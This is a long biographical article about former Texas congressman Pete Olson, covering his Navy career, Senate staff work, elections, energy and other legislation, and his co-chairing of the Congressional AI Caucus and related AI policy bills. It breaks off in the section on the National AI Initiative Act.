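# Pete Olson: Navy pilot, Senate aide, Texas congressman and co-chair of the first Congressional AI Caucus

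## How did Pete Olson reach Congress?

Pete Olson is a Republican who represented Texas's 22nd congressional district, the suburbs south and southwest of Houston, in the US House of Representatives from January 2009 to January 2021. Before that he spent about nine years as a Navy officer and about nine more as an aide to two Texas senators. From his second term he sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Each House committee writes and amends bills in one area of law before the full House votes on them, and its subcommittees handle parts of that area. In May 2017 Olson and John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, started the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (the AI Caucus), which Olson co-chaired until he left office. A congressional caucus is an informal group of members who share an interest, and it cannot pass bills or issue subpoenas. The AI Caucus existed to inform policymakers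 about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, according to its *Our Mission*.

### School, law and the Navy

Olson was born in 1962 at an Army hospital in Fort Lewis, Washington, and his family moved to the Houston area when he was nine. He graduated from Clear Lake High School in 1981, then earned a bachelor's degree from Rice University in Houston in 1985 and a law degree from the University of Texas in 1988. These dates come from his congressional biography, which the conference organizer Concordia reprints in *Congressman Pete Olson*.

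Olson, who later co-chaired a caucus on AI, may have studied computer science at Rice, but neither he nor the university appears to have confirmed this publicly. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that compiles candidates' records, lists a B.A. in computer science. The congressional biography lists only "B.A.", as does the entry from the Biographical Directory of Congress in Infoplease's *Pete OLSON, Congress, TX (1962)*. The Vote Smart entry also includes his favorite films and radio channels, which probably came from Olson or his staff, so the degree subject may have come from them too. But the same entry has at least one clear mistake about his Senate jobs.

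Olson took the oath to join the Navy in July 1988, on the day he finished the Texas bar exam. The Lone Star Flight Museum's *Pete Olson, Immediate Past Chair* connects the choice to a long-held dream of going into space. He attended Aviation Officer Candidate School in 1989 and earned his wings as a naval aviator in March 1991.

He flew the P-3C Orion, a four-engine turboprop that hunts submarines from land bases. Its crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that radio underwater sound back to the plane. The U.S. Naval Academy's *P-3C Orion* describes a directional type that also gives the sound's bearing, so bearings from two buoys can fix a submarine's position. The plane also carries a magnetic anomaly detector, which senses the small disturbance that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The crew can attack with torpedoes or depth bombs.

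This work takes a crew of eleven: three pilots, two naval flight officers, two flight engineers, three sensor operators and a technician. The aircraft is large so that it can fly long missions. According to the U.S. Navy's *P-3C Orion* (2021), a P-3C can fly out 1,346 nautical miles, patrol for three hours at 1,500 feet and return.

Olson flew from Hawaii. His deployments took him north to the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, and west to the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean. He also flew over the Persian Gulf to help enforce international sanctions on Iraq. In 1994 the Pacific Fleet named his crew its best in anti-submarine warfare, according to his congressional biography.

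Olson's HuffPost author biography dates his Gulf missions to 1994, "after Operation Desert Storm", the US-led campaign that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. That date fits Up Close Magazine's *HONK If You Love Pete!*, an interview he and his wife gave at the end of his time in Congress, which says the Gulf deployment began seven months after their wedding in 1993. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Rep. Pete Olson announces he won't seek reelection* (2019) says he served as an aviator during the Gulf War, but he can't have flown in it as a qualified naval aviator, because the fighting stopped at the end of February 1991 and he got his wings in March. Vote Smart lists a Southwest Asia Service Medal among his decorations, but that medal covers service in the region until late 1995 and does not show that he flew in the war.

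Then the Navy decommissioned his squadron. Olson told Up Close Magazine that he had been home for two or three weeks and was looking forward to something like a vacation in Hawaii when he got orders to report to Washington. He worked first for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military officers who advise the president and the secretary of defense. In 1995 he became a naval liaison officer to the Senate.

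A Senate liaison officer is the service's go-between with senators and their aides. According to the U.S. Army's *Senate Liaison Division*, officers in the Army's equivalent office answer senators' questions, explain the service's policies and needs, report back on what Congress is doing, and arrange and escort official travel. The Navy job was presumably much the same. The post taught Olson how the Senate works and put him in regular contact with the people who later hired him.

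Sources differ on when his active duty ended. The congressional directory entry and Ballotpedia's *Pete Olson* give 1997, while Vote Smart and the Lone Star Flight Museum give 1998. Olson told Up Close Magazine that his commitment was up in 1998. He may have left around the turn of the year, since the directory lists his Naval Reserve service as starting in 1998. He remained a reservist until 2009, a period that included all his years as a Senate aide.

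### Working for Gramm and Cornyn

When Olson left active duty, he planned to go home and work for NASA, whose Johnson Space Center is close to where he grew up. But he and his wife liked Washington and had started a family there, so in 1998 he took a job with Phil Gramm, the senior Republican senator from Texas.

Olson started as a legislative aide to Senator Gramm. Legislative aides follow bills in a few assigned subjects, meet people who want to change them and advise the senator on how to vote. Olson rose to deputy chief of staff. When Gramm retired in 2002, Texas elected another Republican, John Cornyn, to the seat, and Cornyn made Olson his first chief of staff. The chief of staff is the top aide in a Senate office, who hires and manages the other aides, controls the budget and is usually the senator's closest adviser.

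Two published accounts of this period contain errors. The HuffPost biography dates Olson's start as Cornyn's chief of staff to 2001, a year before Cornyn won the seat. Vote Smart places Olson's deputy's job of 1998 to 2002 in Cornyn's office, but he was working for Senator Gramm in those years.

The date of his return to Texas, a third discrepancy, mattered more because it bore on the main charge against him in 2008. His congressional biography gives 2005, but nearly everything else points to 2007. He was Cornyn's chief of staff in Washington until that year, and he and his wife both remember it as the year their lives changed. *Texas Runoff Could Become Nasty* (2008), in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, reported during the campaign that he had moved to Fort Bend County the year before. It added that he had not lived in the district for almost two decades. The 2005 date looks like a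 simple error.

### The race for Tom DeLay's old seat

The 22nd district was strongly Republican, and for years its congressman was Tom DeLay, who rose to House majority leader, the majority party's second-ranking post in the chamber. After a grand jury indicted him in a Texas campaign finance case, DeLay resigned in June 2006. He had already won that year's Republican primary, and courts blocked the party from putting another name on the November ballot, according to *RESULT*, from the immigration advocacy group America's Voice. The party's preferred candidate, the former Houston councilwoman Shelley Sekula Gibbs, had to run as a write-in, so her supporters had to enter her name themselves. She lost to the Democrat, Nick Lampson.

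Sekula Gibbs did serve briefly in Congress, because on the same day she won a separate election to fill the last weeks of DeLay's term. The staff she inherited from DeLay quit together and alleged mistreatment, and she fell out with most of the Texas Republicans in the House.

So the party had an unusually winnable seat for 2008 and a well-known candidate whom its own congressmen did not want. Several leading Republicans approached Olson in 2007 and he agreed to run. Ten candidates entered the primary on March 4, 2008. (Up Close Magazine has twelve, but the official returns list ten.) Texas requires a majority to win a nomination, and nobody came close, so the top two went to a runoff. The official figures are in the FEC's *2008 U.S. House of Representatives Results*, published by the Federal Election Commission:

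| Vote in 2008 | Olson | Main opponent | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican primary, March 4 | 11,634 (20.71%) | Sekula Gibbs, 16,697 (29.73%) | 56,164 |
| Republican runoff, April 8 | 15,511 (68.52%) | Sekula Gibbs, 7,125 (31.48%) | 22,636 |
| General election, November 4 | 161,996 (52.43%) | Lampson, 140,160 (45.36%) | 308,995 |

In the five weeks between the primary and the runoff, Sekula Gibbs cast Olson as a Washington insider. Her campaign put out a "fact sheet" noting that he owned a home in Northern Virginia, had more support than she did from Washington lobbyists and had moved to the district six months earlier to run. She said he seemed to be "just passing through". Drucker (2008), in *Texas*, confirmed the timing of the move and added that Olson had grown up in the district and lived there until he finished high school. The Hill reported that she also ran an advertisement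 about his years in the capital. In ABC13's *Gloves off in District 22 race*, she contrasted his six months in the district with her own twenty-odd years in the community, where she had a medical practice.

Sekula Gibbs had a case. Olson had worked in Washington from 1994 to 2007, for the military and then for two senators, and the leading Republicans there did support him. Twelve Texas House members and Cornyn signed a letter asking political action committees, the groups that collect and distribute campaign money, to support him. John Boehner, then the Republican leader in the House, also backed him. Roll Call attributed the Texans' support mostly to their experience of Sekula Gibbs in 2006 and thought his Capitol Hill ties had little to do with it. That seems to understate those ties a bit, since one of the signatories had employed him for more than four years, but her own record in Washington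 clearly hurt her with the people who had seen it firsthand.

Jared Woodfill, the Republican chairman in Harris County, which includes Houston, told Roll Call that Olson's career as an aide could be politically deadly if an anti-Washington mood took hold. He listed Olson's military service, ties to Gramm and Cornyn, and likability as strengths. Olson's advisers answered that the attack on him as a Washington insider did not seem to be working, since he had gone from no name recognition to second place. A week before the runoff, Roll Call's *Dead Heat in GOP Race for Texas’ 22nd* (2008) still described a virtual tie.

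Olson won the runoff by more than two to one. Woodfill had expected it to be decided by supporters of the three candidates just behind the leaders, who had taken about 22,400 votes in March. But turnout fell by 60 percent, and most of those people must have stayed home. Olson added fewer than 4,000 votes to his March total, while Sekula Gibbs lost more than 9,500 from hers. She would have beaten him if she had kept her March total. The returns don't show how many of her voters switched to Olson and how many stayed home, but the collapse in her support contributed more to the landslide than any surge towards him.

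Lampson was a harder opponent in that he had money behind him. Party committees and other groups outside the two campaigns spent $3.95 million on the race, according to ProPublica's *Texas’s 22nd District House Race*. The Democrats' House campaign committee spent $2.72 million of that, more than twice as much as its Republican counterpart.

Olson won in November by 21,836 votes, or about seven percentage points. His share rounds to 52 percent in the official FEC count, and the Texas Tribune's *Texas Election Results* has the same totals. John Wieder, a Libertarian, took the remaining 2.21 percent. Accounts often give Olson 53 percent, a figure that probably dates from election night, when O'Brien, in *Olson Scores One of Few GOP Pickups Tonight*, reported a 53–45 split with twelve precincts still to count. Other accounts give 51 percent, which doesn't match the official count either.

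O'Brien called the win an upset. Technically, a challenger had beaten a sitting congressman in a year when Republicans were losing seats across the country. But Roll Call's *Texans Tap Olson for Seat Once Held by DeLay* (2008) had reported in April that Republican insiders expected an Olson nomination to settle the race. Lampson now faced a Republican whose name was on the ballot, which he had not when he won the seat.

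## What did he do in his six terms in the House, and why did he leave?

Olson took his seat on January 6, 2009, in a House that Democrats controlled. His first committees were Transportation and Infrastructure, Homeland Security, and Science and Technology, according to a profile from the Texas Department of Transportation. On the science committee, he was the ranking member, or senior Republican, of the subcommittee on space and aeronautics. This was a good post for a freshman, and it mattered to his constituents because the subcommittee oversees NASA, whose Johnson Space Center is important to the Houston suburbs.

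After he moved to the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2011, much of his legislative work was on energy. He favored what he called an "all of the above" policy of fossil fuels, renewables and nuclear power, but most of his effort went into loosening rules on fossil fuels. His office's web page *Energy*, from 2013 and 2014, promotes the Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried more than 800,000 barrels of oil a day from Canada and the northern states to American refineries. It also lists his support for a bill to abolish the Renewable Fuel Standard, the federal requirement to blend biofuels into gasoline and diesel.

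Before he started the AI Caucus with a Democrat, Olson had also co-chaired a caucus on refineries with Cedric Richmond, a Louisiana Democrat, and one on preventing corrosion with Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat.

Fred Upton, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, made Olson vice chairman of its Energy and Power Subcommittee for 2015 and 2016, ranking him just below the subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, among majority-party members. When Whitfield resigned from Congress on September 6, 2016, Olson took over running the subcommittee and led a hearing on the Federal Power Act the next morning.

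Some biographies therefore call him the subcommittee's chairman. The Washington Examiner's *Texas Republican takes on leadership role in House energy committee* reported that he would take Whitfield's place "as the chairman", and the Lone Star Flight Museum still gives him that title. But in his office's *Olson Assumes Leadership Role On Energy & Power Subcommittee* (2016), Olson called himself vice chairman and thanked Upton for the chance to "oversee subcommittee operations in Whitfield's absence". He did the chairman's job for about four months, a period that included an election. In January 2017 the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Resolution* named Upton chairman of the subcommittee, now called Energy, and Olson vice chairman again. Olson also sat on the subcommittees for the environment and for communications and technology.

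### The bill on emergency power orders

Olson's most consequential legislation dealt with a conflict between federal electricity law and environmental law. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run during an electricity emergency, but a plant that obeyed could exceed its pollution limits and then face fines or lawsuits. Gene Green, a Texas Democrat who cosponsored Olson's bill, gave the House the example of a company that has idled a plant because it has used up its Clean Air Act emissions limit for the year. If the department then orders the plant to generate power, the company has to break either the order or the limit.

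Olson's solution was H.R. 271, whose full text is in the Congressional Record's *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2013* (2013). Under the bill, actions needed to comply with an emergency order would not count as violating any federal, state or local environmental law. The government would have to limit such orders to the hours needed to meet the emergency and, as far as practicable, minimize environmental harm. An order that might conflict with environmental law would expire after 90 days, but the government could renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the relevant environmental agency. It could reject that agency's conditions if they would interfere with the emergency response, but it would have to explain why publicly.

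The House passed the first version by voice vote on August 1, 2012, according to *The Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act (H.R. 4273)* (2012). It passed the second version, H.R. 271, on May 22, 2013, also with support from both parties. That bill was placed on the Senate's calendar in June but went no further, according to LegiScan's *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2013* (2013). Olson introduced it again in March 2015 as H.R. 1558.

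That December Congress put the measure into the FAST Act, a large transportation law. Section 61002 of the act (U.S. Congress, 2015) has the same title and opening wording as Olson's bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the same waiver, limit on hours and renewable 90-day term in the 2015 amendment. So the substance of his bill became law, although none of his three separate bills did.

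Some later uses of the power fit the problem Olson had described. During a heat wave in Texas in September 2023, the department let one coal-fired unit and 16 gas-fired units exceed pollution limits if the grid needed them. The order covered four hours on each of two days. From June 2017 to March 2019, the department's orders kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available despite limits on mercury emissions while a company built a transmission line.

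In 2013 Olson told the House that the government had used this authority only about half a dozen times in 30 years. He expected emergency orders "to be the exception and not the rule", though he worried that plant closures would make them more common. The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events that led to orders between 2000 and October 1, 2026, and 23 of those began in 2025 or 2026.

Many of the recent orders covered storms and heat waves, and grid operators had asked for them. But since May 2025 the Trump administration has also used the power to stop power plants from retiring, which appears to be new. By October 2026 it had done this to seven plants, six of them coal-fired, and the grid operators do not appear to have requested any of those orders.

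The first was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years planning to replace it, and both Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Three states and several environmental groups sued, and on September 11, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. The court held that the law covers only grid risks that need an immediate response from the department in particular, and that state regulators normally handle planned retirements.

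The department disagreed, asked the full court to rehear the case and, on November 13, issued a seventh order for the same plant. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) reported environmental groups' estimate that keeping the plant open costs Midwestern families more than $600,000 a day. At that rate, eighteen months would cost about $325 million, which is consistent with the owner's figure of more than $300 million in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). On November 30, the department announced another order to keep coal-fired generation running, this time in Florida (*Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*, Department of Energy, 2026).

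The department has had the power to issue these orders since 1935. Olson's amendment protects a plant from environmental penalties for obeying one. The 90-day term looked like a safeguard in 2013 but has turned out to be a weak one, because the amendment did not limit the number of renewals. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department could potentially renew an order indefinitely, although the courts may now stop it.

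### Ozone, the Doolittle Raiders and Hurricane Harvey

His other major energy bill was much more partisan. Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the highest concentration that it considers safe to breathe. In 2015 it lowered the limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion.

Olson argued that the EPA imposed a new ozone limit while businesses were still paying to meet the old one, set in 2008. In *Energy*, published by his office, he wrote that Houston's industry had already cut ozone levels by 18 percent in a decade and that some parts of the country might never be able to meet the new limit. He introduced a bill on ozone limits in 2016 and another, H.R. 806, in 2017.

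H.R. 806 would have delayed the 2015 ozone limit by eight years. It would also have made permanent changes, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *Regulatory Developments*. The EPA would have had to review its air quality standards every ten years instead of every five, and it could have weighed other factors against human health when revising the ozone limit. This second change went well beyond Olson's complaint about overlapping deadlines.

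Opponents focused on the delay. EDF Action, an environmental advocacy group, said in *House Passes Bill That Would Stall Smog Protections* (2017) that it would cause 230,000 extra childhood asthma attacks a year. The House passed the bill 229 to 199 on July 18, 2017 (Biesecker, *House votes to delay Obama-era smog reductions*, 2017). Only four Democrats voted for it and eleven Republicans voted against it (ProPublica, *House Vote 391*), but the bill never became law.

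The Doolittle Raiders bill was far easier to pass. Olson proposed awarding the Congressional Gold Medal, Congress's highest civilian honor, to the 80 American airmen who bombed Japan on April 18, 1942. His bill, H.R. 1209, had 309 cosponsors, according to the pilots' association AOPA, and passed the House on May 19, 2014, when only four of the Raiders were still alive. President Obama signed it four days later as *Public Law 113-106* (2014). The medal went to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force.

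In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded much of the Houston area and hit Olson's district hard. Texas's members of Congress pressed for relief money together. Olson spoke at their press conference on an emergency funding bill that September, and he wore a Houston Astros jersey around the Capitol to draw attention to the cause. This was mostly publicity for a joint effort, and it is hard to say how much of Texas's relief money was due to him.

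### Impeachment, civil rights and the Clintons

In November 2013 Olson led a group of House Republicans who wanted to impeach Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general. Roll Call's *GOP Lawmakers Release Holder Articles of Impeachment* describes the four charges. The first accused Holder of withholding documents about Operation Fast and Furious, in which a federal agency let thousands of illegally purchased guns reach drug cartels. The others accused him of refusing to enforce certain laws, refusing to prosecute tax officials over the disclosure of political donors' records, and giving Congress false testimony about an investigation of a Fox News reporter.

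Olson said he had not taken the decision lightly, and that Congress had to act if Holder would not provide answers. The House had voted to hold Holder in contempt in 2012, so others shared Olson's complaint about documents. The charge about enforcing laws was weaker. One of those laws was the Defense of Marriage Act, which the administration considered unconstitutional. Olson's group answered that only the Supreme Court could decide that, but the Court had struck down the act's central provision five months earlier.

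LegiScan's *US HR411* (2013) shows that the resolution gained 30 sponsors, all Republicans, and died in committee. Republicans controlled the House, so Olson's own party let it die. When Holder announced his resignation the next year, Olson said in his office's *Olson Reacts to Holder Resignation Announcement* (2014) that he was pleased but had hoped impeachment would bring it about.

Olson introduced the Civil Rights Uniformity Act in 2016 and again in June 2017. The Obama administration had told schools that the ban on sex discrimination in federal civil rights laws covered gender identity. Under Olson's bill, a federal civil rights law would protect gender identity or transgender status only if it explicitly named them (Snopes, 2017). "Man" and "woman" in those laws would refer only to a person's genetic sex.

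Olson presented the bill as a question of who makes the law, telling CBN News that the Founding Fathers never meant "unelected bureaucrats" to redefine gender. An advocate for transgender people told Vice that it would declare "open season" for discrimination, especially in states without their own protections. Both versions of the bill stalled in committee. In 2020 the Supreme Court adopted the reading Olson had tried to rule out, holding in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work protects transgender employees.

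In a Houston radio interview in June 2017, Olson made a claim that he had to take back. He was speculating about a private conversation in 2016 between former president Bill Clinton and Loretta Lynch, then the attorney general, whose department was investigating Hillary Clinton's emails. According to PolitiFact, Olson said Clinton had told Lynch, "We killed Vince Foster." Foster was a White House lawyer who died in 1993, and every official investigation found that he had killed himself.

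Eleven days later a liberal group publicized the interview, and Livingston (2017) asked Olson's office whether he had new evidence. He replied that he had taken the accusations "a step too far" and regretted his choice of words. In the same statement, he accused Hillary Clinton of breaking the law. So he withdrew the murder claim but did not apologize to the Clintons.

### The 2018 election and his retirement

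None of this had hurt him much with voters by 2016. Olson won 67 percent of the vote in 2010 and 64 percent in 2012, and beat Frank Briscoe in 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on him. In 2016 he had 181,864 votes to 123,670 for the Democrat, Mark Gibson, a margin of about 19 points. (HuffPost has 21 points, which those totals don't support.)

But the district was changing. Mitt Romney won it by 25 points in 2012, and Donald Trump won it by only eight in 2016. By 2019 it was 40 percent white, 26 percent Hispanic, 19 percent Asian and 12 percent Black, and 43 percent of its adults had college degrees, according to the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive elections are.

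Olson's opponent in 2018 was Sri Preston Kulkarni, a former diplomat with an Indian father and a mother descended from the Texas founder Sam Houston. Kulkarni's campaign courted immigrant voters with phone banks and leaflets in 13 languages. He had raised $1.1 million by late October, compared with Olson's $1.4 million.

At one campaign stop, Olson called Kulkarni a "liberal, liberal, liberal Indo-American who's a carpetbagger" and wondered aloud whether Kulkarni's online donations came from overseas. HuffPost's *Texas Congressman Won't Say Why He Labeled Opponent 'Indo-American Carpetbagger'* reports that a woman at a later event asked Olson why he had brought up his opponent's race. He answered, "I didn't mention his race. Carpetbagger's not a race," and did not explain why he had called Kulkarni "Indo-American."

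Even "carpetbagger" was an odd charge for Olson to make. Kulkarni had grown up in what was then the 22nd district and moved back to the area in 2017, after years abroad. A rival had made the same charge against Olson in 2008.

During the same campaign, Olson said "terrorists from Pakistan" had carried out the September 11 attacks. None of the 19 hijackers was Pakistani, and he later said he had misspoken. Critics suspected he was appealing to anti-Pakistani feeling among Indian American voters. Olson also claimed at a rally that the billionaire George Soros was funding Kulkarni, but The Intercept (2018) reported that this was untrue.

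Olson won by about five points, 51 percent to 47. Democrats took control of the House in the same election, which put him in the minority and ended his vice chairmanship. Kulkarni soon started a second campaign. Between April and June 2019 he raised $420,000 to Olson's $373,000, by the Cook Political Report's count. (Roll Call's *Texas Rep. Pete Olson not running for reelection in 2020* has $421,000 and $377,000.)

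Olson also faced a possible primary challenge. Troy Nehls, the Republican sheriff of Fort Bend County, had considered running against him in the previous primary. Nehls had now announced that he would not run for sheriff again, which left him free to run for Congress.

On July 25, 2019, Olson announced that he would not run in 2020. His full statement, published in Fox 26 Houston's *Rep. Pete Olson will not seek reelection in 2020*, is mostly about his family. He wrote that his wife had done most of the work of raising their two children, and that her mother's health problems now required more care. He said it was time to take his own advice after years of advocating policies that put families first.

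Political analysts paid more attention to the race. The Cook Political Report said that Kulkarni had nearly taken Olson by surprise in 2018 and would have much more help from Washington the second time. It moved the seat from "Lean Republican" to "Toss Up" and noted that Republicans hoped for a stronger candidate than Olson. A spokesman for the Democrats' House campaign committee, whose job was to promote the party's side, said that Olson was retiring "instead of being thrown out of office".

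Olson's family reasons were specific, and there is no good reason to doubt them, but the race probably played a part too. Another term would have meant an expensive campaign, perhaps two, for a seat in the minority. He could still have won, though. A gap of less than $50,000 in one quarter is small, and analysts still gave him the edge on the day he quit. He was also not the only one leaving, as The Texas Tribune soon counted three Texas Republicans who had decided not to run again.

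Nehls won the nomination and beat Kulkarni in November 2020 by about seven points, slightly more than Olson's margin in his last race. The result shows that a Republican could still win the seat, but it doesn't prove that Olson would have, because Kulkarni had lost some support among Indian American voters, as The Intercept (2020) reported shortly before the vote.

Since leaving office, Olson has worked at the law firm Hance Scarborough and chaired the Lone Star Flight Museum in Houston. By late 2026, the museum listed him as its immediate past chair.

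## How did he come to AI policy, and what did he do there?

Olson does not appear to have explained publicly how he became interested in AI. The closest he came was in an interview he and Delaney gave NPR in October 2017, five months after they started the AI Caucus. Asked why they had formed it, Olson listed some issues that AI raises, such as safety, cybersecurity and ethics. According to the highlights in GBH's *Lawmakers* (2017), he also said that people of his generation hear "AI" and think of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew. "So our job right now is to educate our colleagues," he said.

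There are some plausible reasons Olson came to AI policy, though they are guesses. He may have had a degree in computer science, and he sat on the House subcommittee for communications and technology. He had also co-chaired caucuses with Democrats, so he would have been an easy Republican for Delaney to ask.

### Who started the AI Caucus?

The offices of Rep. John Delaney and Olson announced the caucus in nearly the same text, but described Olson's role differently. *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, from Delaney's office, says that Delaney "has launched" the group, with Olson as co-chair, and that Delaney "first founded" it in 2015. *Olson Helps Launch Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, Olson's version on Vote Smart, says that Olson "joined with" Delaney to launch it.

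Later accounts gave Olson more of the credit. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, a report on a conference in December 2019, says Olson formed the caucus with Delaney. Federal Times covered the same event and described Olson as the man "who founded the AI caucus", without mentioning Delaney. Delaney had left Congress by then, and Olson appeared on stage at the conference.

The caucus was probably Delaney's idea, and Olson co-founded the version that began in May 2017. Two reports from that June, Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* and The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*, name both men as founders, but Delaney speaks for the caucus in both. Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney* calls him the founder. The caucus's website also called him the founder while Olson was co-chair. This is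 fairly strong evidence, since Olson had every reason to correct it.

The claim about 2015 is harder to check. House caucuses have to register again in each two-year Congress, so Delaney could have founded one in 2015 and relaunched it in 2017. But there seems to be little record of an earlier caucus, and reporters in 2017 treated the group as new.

Olson also mattered because he was the only Republican among the seven members named in the launch releases. The others were Delaney, Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. Without Olson, the caucus could not have called itself bipartisan at a time when Republicans controlled the House.

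### How the caucus worked

The caucus held its first briefing on June 28, 2017, with IBM. David Kenny, who ran IBM's AI product Watson, spoke to reporters alongside Delaney and Dean Garfield, president of a trade association for technology companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple. Delaney said he wanted to give lawmakers a "balanced perspective" on AI. Kenny and Garfield were odd first speakers if balance was the aim, since both represented companies that sell AI. The Hill reported that all three dismissed fears of widespread job losses.

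They did not agree on everything, though. Delaney compared AI to globalization, which he thought had been good overall but had hurt people whom the government should have helped. He was willing to discuss wage support for some jobs, and taxes on automation to pay for it. Kenny had just called a robot tax and universal basic income "short term cop-outs" in an open letter to Congress, and he wanted changes to education instead.

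The caucus had no clear legislative agenda, which Nextgov noted was rare. Delaney thought it was too early to discuss specific solutions. Olson expressed the same idea in a motto he repeated for the next three years, "educate, then legislate". Experts would brief members first, and members would then write bills in their own names.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said at a Politico event in September 2019 that seven House committees shared responsibility for technology, so "no committee is in charge of AI", MeriTalk reported. That was a practical reason to have an AI caucus, which could draw members from all seven. But a caucus has no power over committees, and Foster wanted a permanent committee on technology.

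The caucus could also make public statements. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly told Congress that AI would help the company remove fake news, hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Delaney and Olson replied in a caucus statement, *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, that Facebook should tell Congress more about how it planned to use AI, prevent bias and protect privacy, though they could not require it to do so.

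Delaney left the House at the end of 2018. That December, he, Olson and Dingell appeared at an Axios event on the future of AI (Axios, 2018). The same day, Olson called Delaney a "trailblazer" and said he himself would stay on as co-chair (Office of Rep. Pete Olson, *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*). Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, replaced Delaney as co-chair.

By September 2019, the caucus had 24 of the House's 435 members. McNerney said about 15 members of Congress came to a typical meeting, and that staff packed the room even on days when most people were leaving for their home districts. He may have exaggerated a little, since he was one of the organizers, but most caucus meetings draw far fewer than 15 members. GovCIO Media & Research attributed the turnout partly to worry about jobs.

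### The FUTURE of AI Act

In October 2017, less than four months after calling it too early for specific solutions, Delaney told NPR about a bill he was working on with Olson. They introduced it as H.R. 4625 on December 12, 2017, while Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced the same bill in the Senate.

The bill fit the motto because its main purpose was to gather information. It would have put the Commerce Department in charge of federal AI policy and told it to create an advisory committee. The committee would have had 18 months to recommend how government and business could address changes to the workforce, privacy, American competitiveness and bias in AI systems. Its members would have included civil liberties groups, unions, universities, manufacturers and technology companies, according to the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill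 to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017).

The sponsors had somewhat different hopes for it. Markey stressed the harm automation could do to workers and privacy. Olson said the committee would help the government enable "growth and advancement in this exciting field", while giving Congress the means to address problems later. Delaney, who led the House effort, wanted federal departments to start forecasting AI's effects too. The Treasury, for example, could cover financial markets, and the Labor Department employment.

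Delaney and Olson asked colleagues for support in their Facebook statement, but the bill never left committee. Its last recorded step was a referral to the Subcommittee on Research and Technology on May 22, 2018, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The Senate version stopped at the Commerce Committee.

### Getting federal agencies to talk to each other

In his last two years, Olson's main practical concern was that federal agencies were developing AI separately. The Defense Department had set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and the Energy Department had its own AI office. "Let's talk guys, no duplicates, spend our taxpayer dollars wisely," Olson said at the conference in December 2019. Federal Times pointed out that agencies already had at least one AI partnership, between the Pentagon's center and the General Services Administration, which handles buildings,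 purchasing and technology services for other agencies.

GovCIO Media & Research reported that Olson had introduced a bill to help agencies collaborate on AI. It did not name the bill, and none that clearly fits has come to light. It may be one of the 14 bills that ProPublica's *Bills Sponsored by Pete Olson* counts for 2019 and 2020. Two bills match the description, but Olson and his colleagues did not introduce the National AI Initiative Act until three months after the conference, and Olson did not sponsor the AI in Government Act, which already existed. The reporter may have confused his bill with McNerney's, or Olson may have been describing a bill he was still preparing.

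### The AI in Government Act

McNerney and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the AI in Government Act on May 8, 2019 (U.S. Congress, *H.R. 2575*, 2019). The bill dealt with the government's own use of AI and had three main parts.

First, it would create an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration for five years. The center would advise agencies, bring them together with outside experts and publish information about their AI projects. Second, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and regulations, would have 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. The guidance would have to cover discrimination and civil liberties. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish a plan for following it, or state that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Third, the government's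 personnel office would create or update a job category for AI work, which would make specialists easier to hire.

The House passed the bill by voice vote on September 14, 2020, under a procedure that requires two-thirds support and limits debate. The Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) prints the full debate, in which Olson did not speak, and LegiScan's *US HB2575* lists only McNerney and Meadows as sponsors. Olson's role was to promote the bill, and Smith reported for MeriTalk that he and McNerney argued for it at an online conference on October 23, while it waited in the Senate.

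Congress added the bill to the Consolidated Appropriations Act, a huge year-end spending law, and the Senate never voted on it separately. The U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives December 27, 2020, as the date of enactment, so the guidance was due in September 2021. ExecutiveGov reported that Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, later asked OMB for an update on how it was carrying out the law, which suggests that progress was slow.

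### The National AI Initiative Act

Olson had a more formal role in the larger of the two laws. On March 12, 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, introduced H.R. 6216 with five other members. U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists them as Frank Lucas (the committee's senior Republican), McNerney, Olson, Dan Lipinski and Randy Weber.

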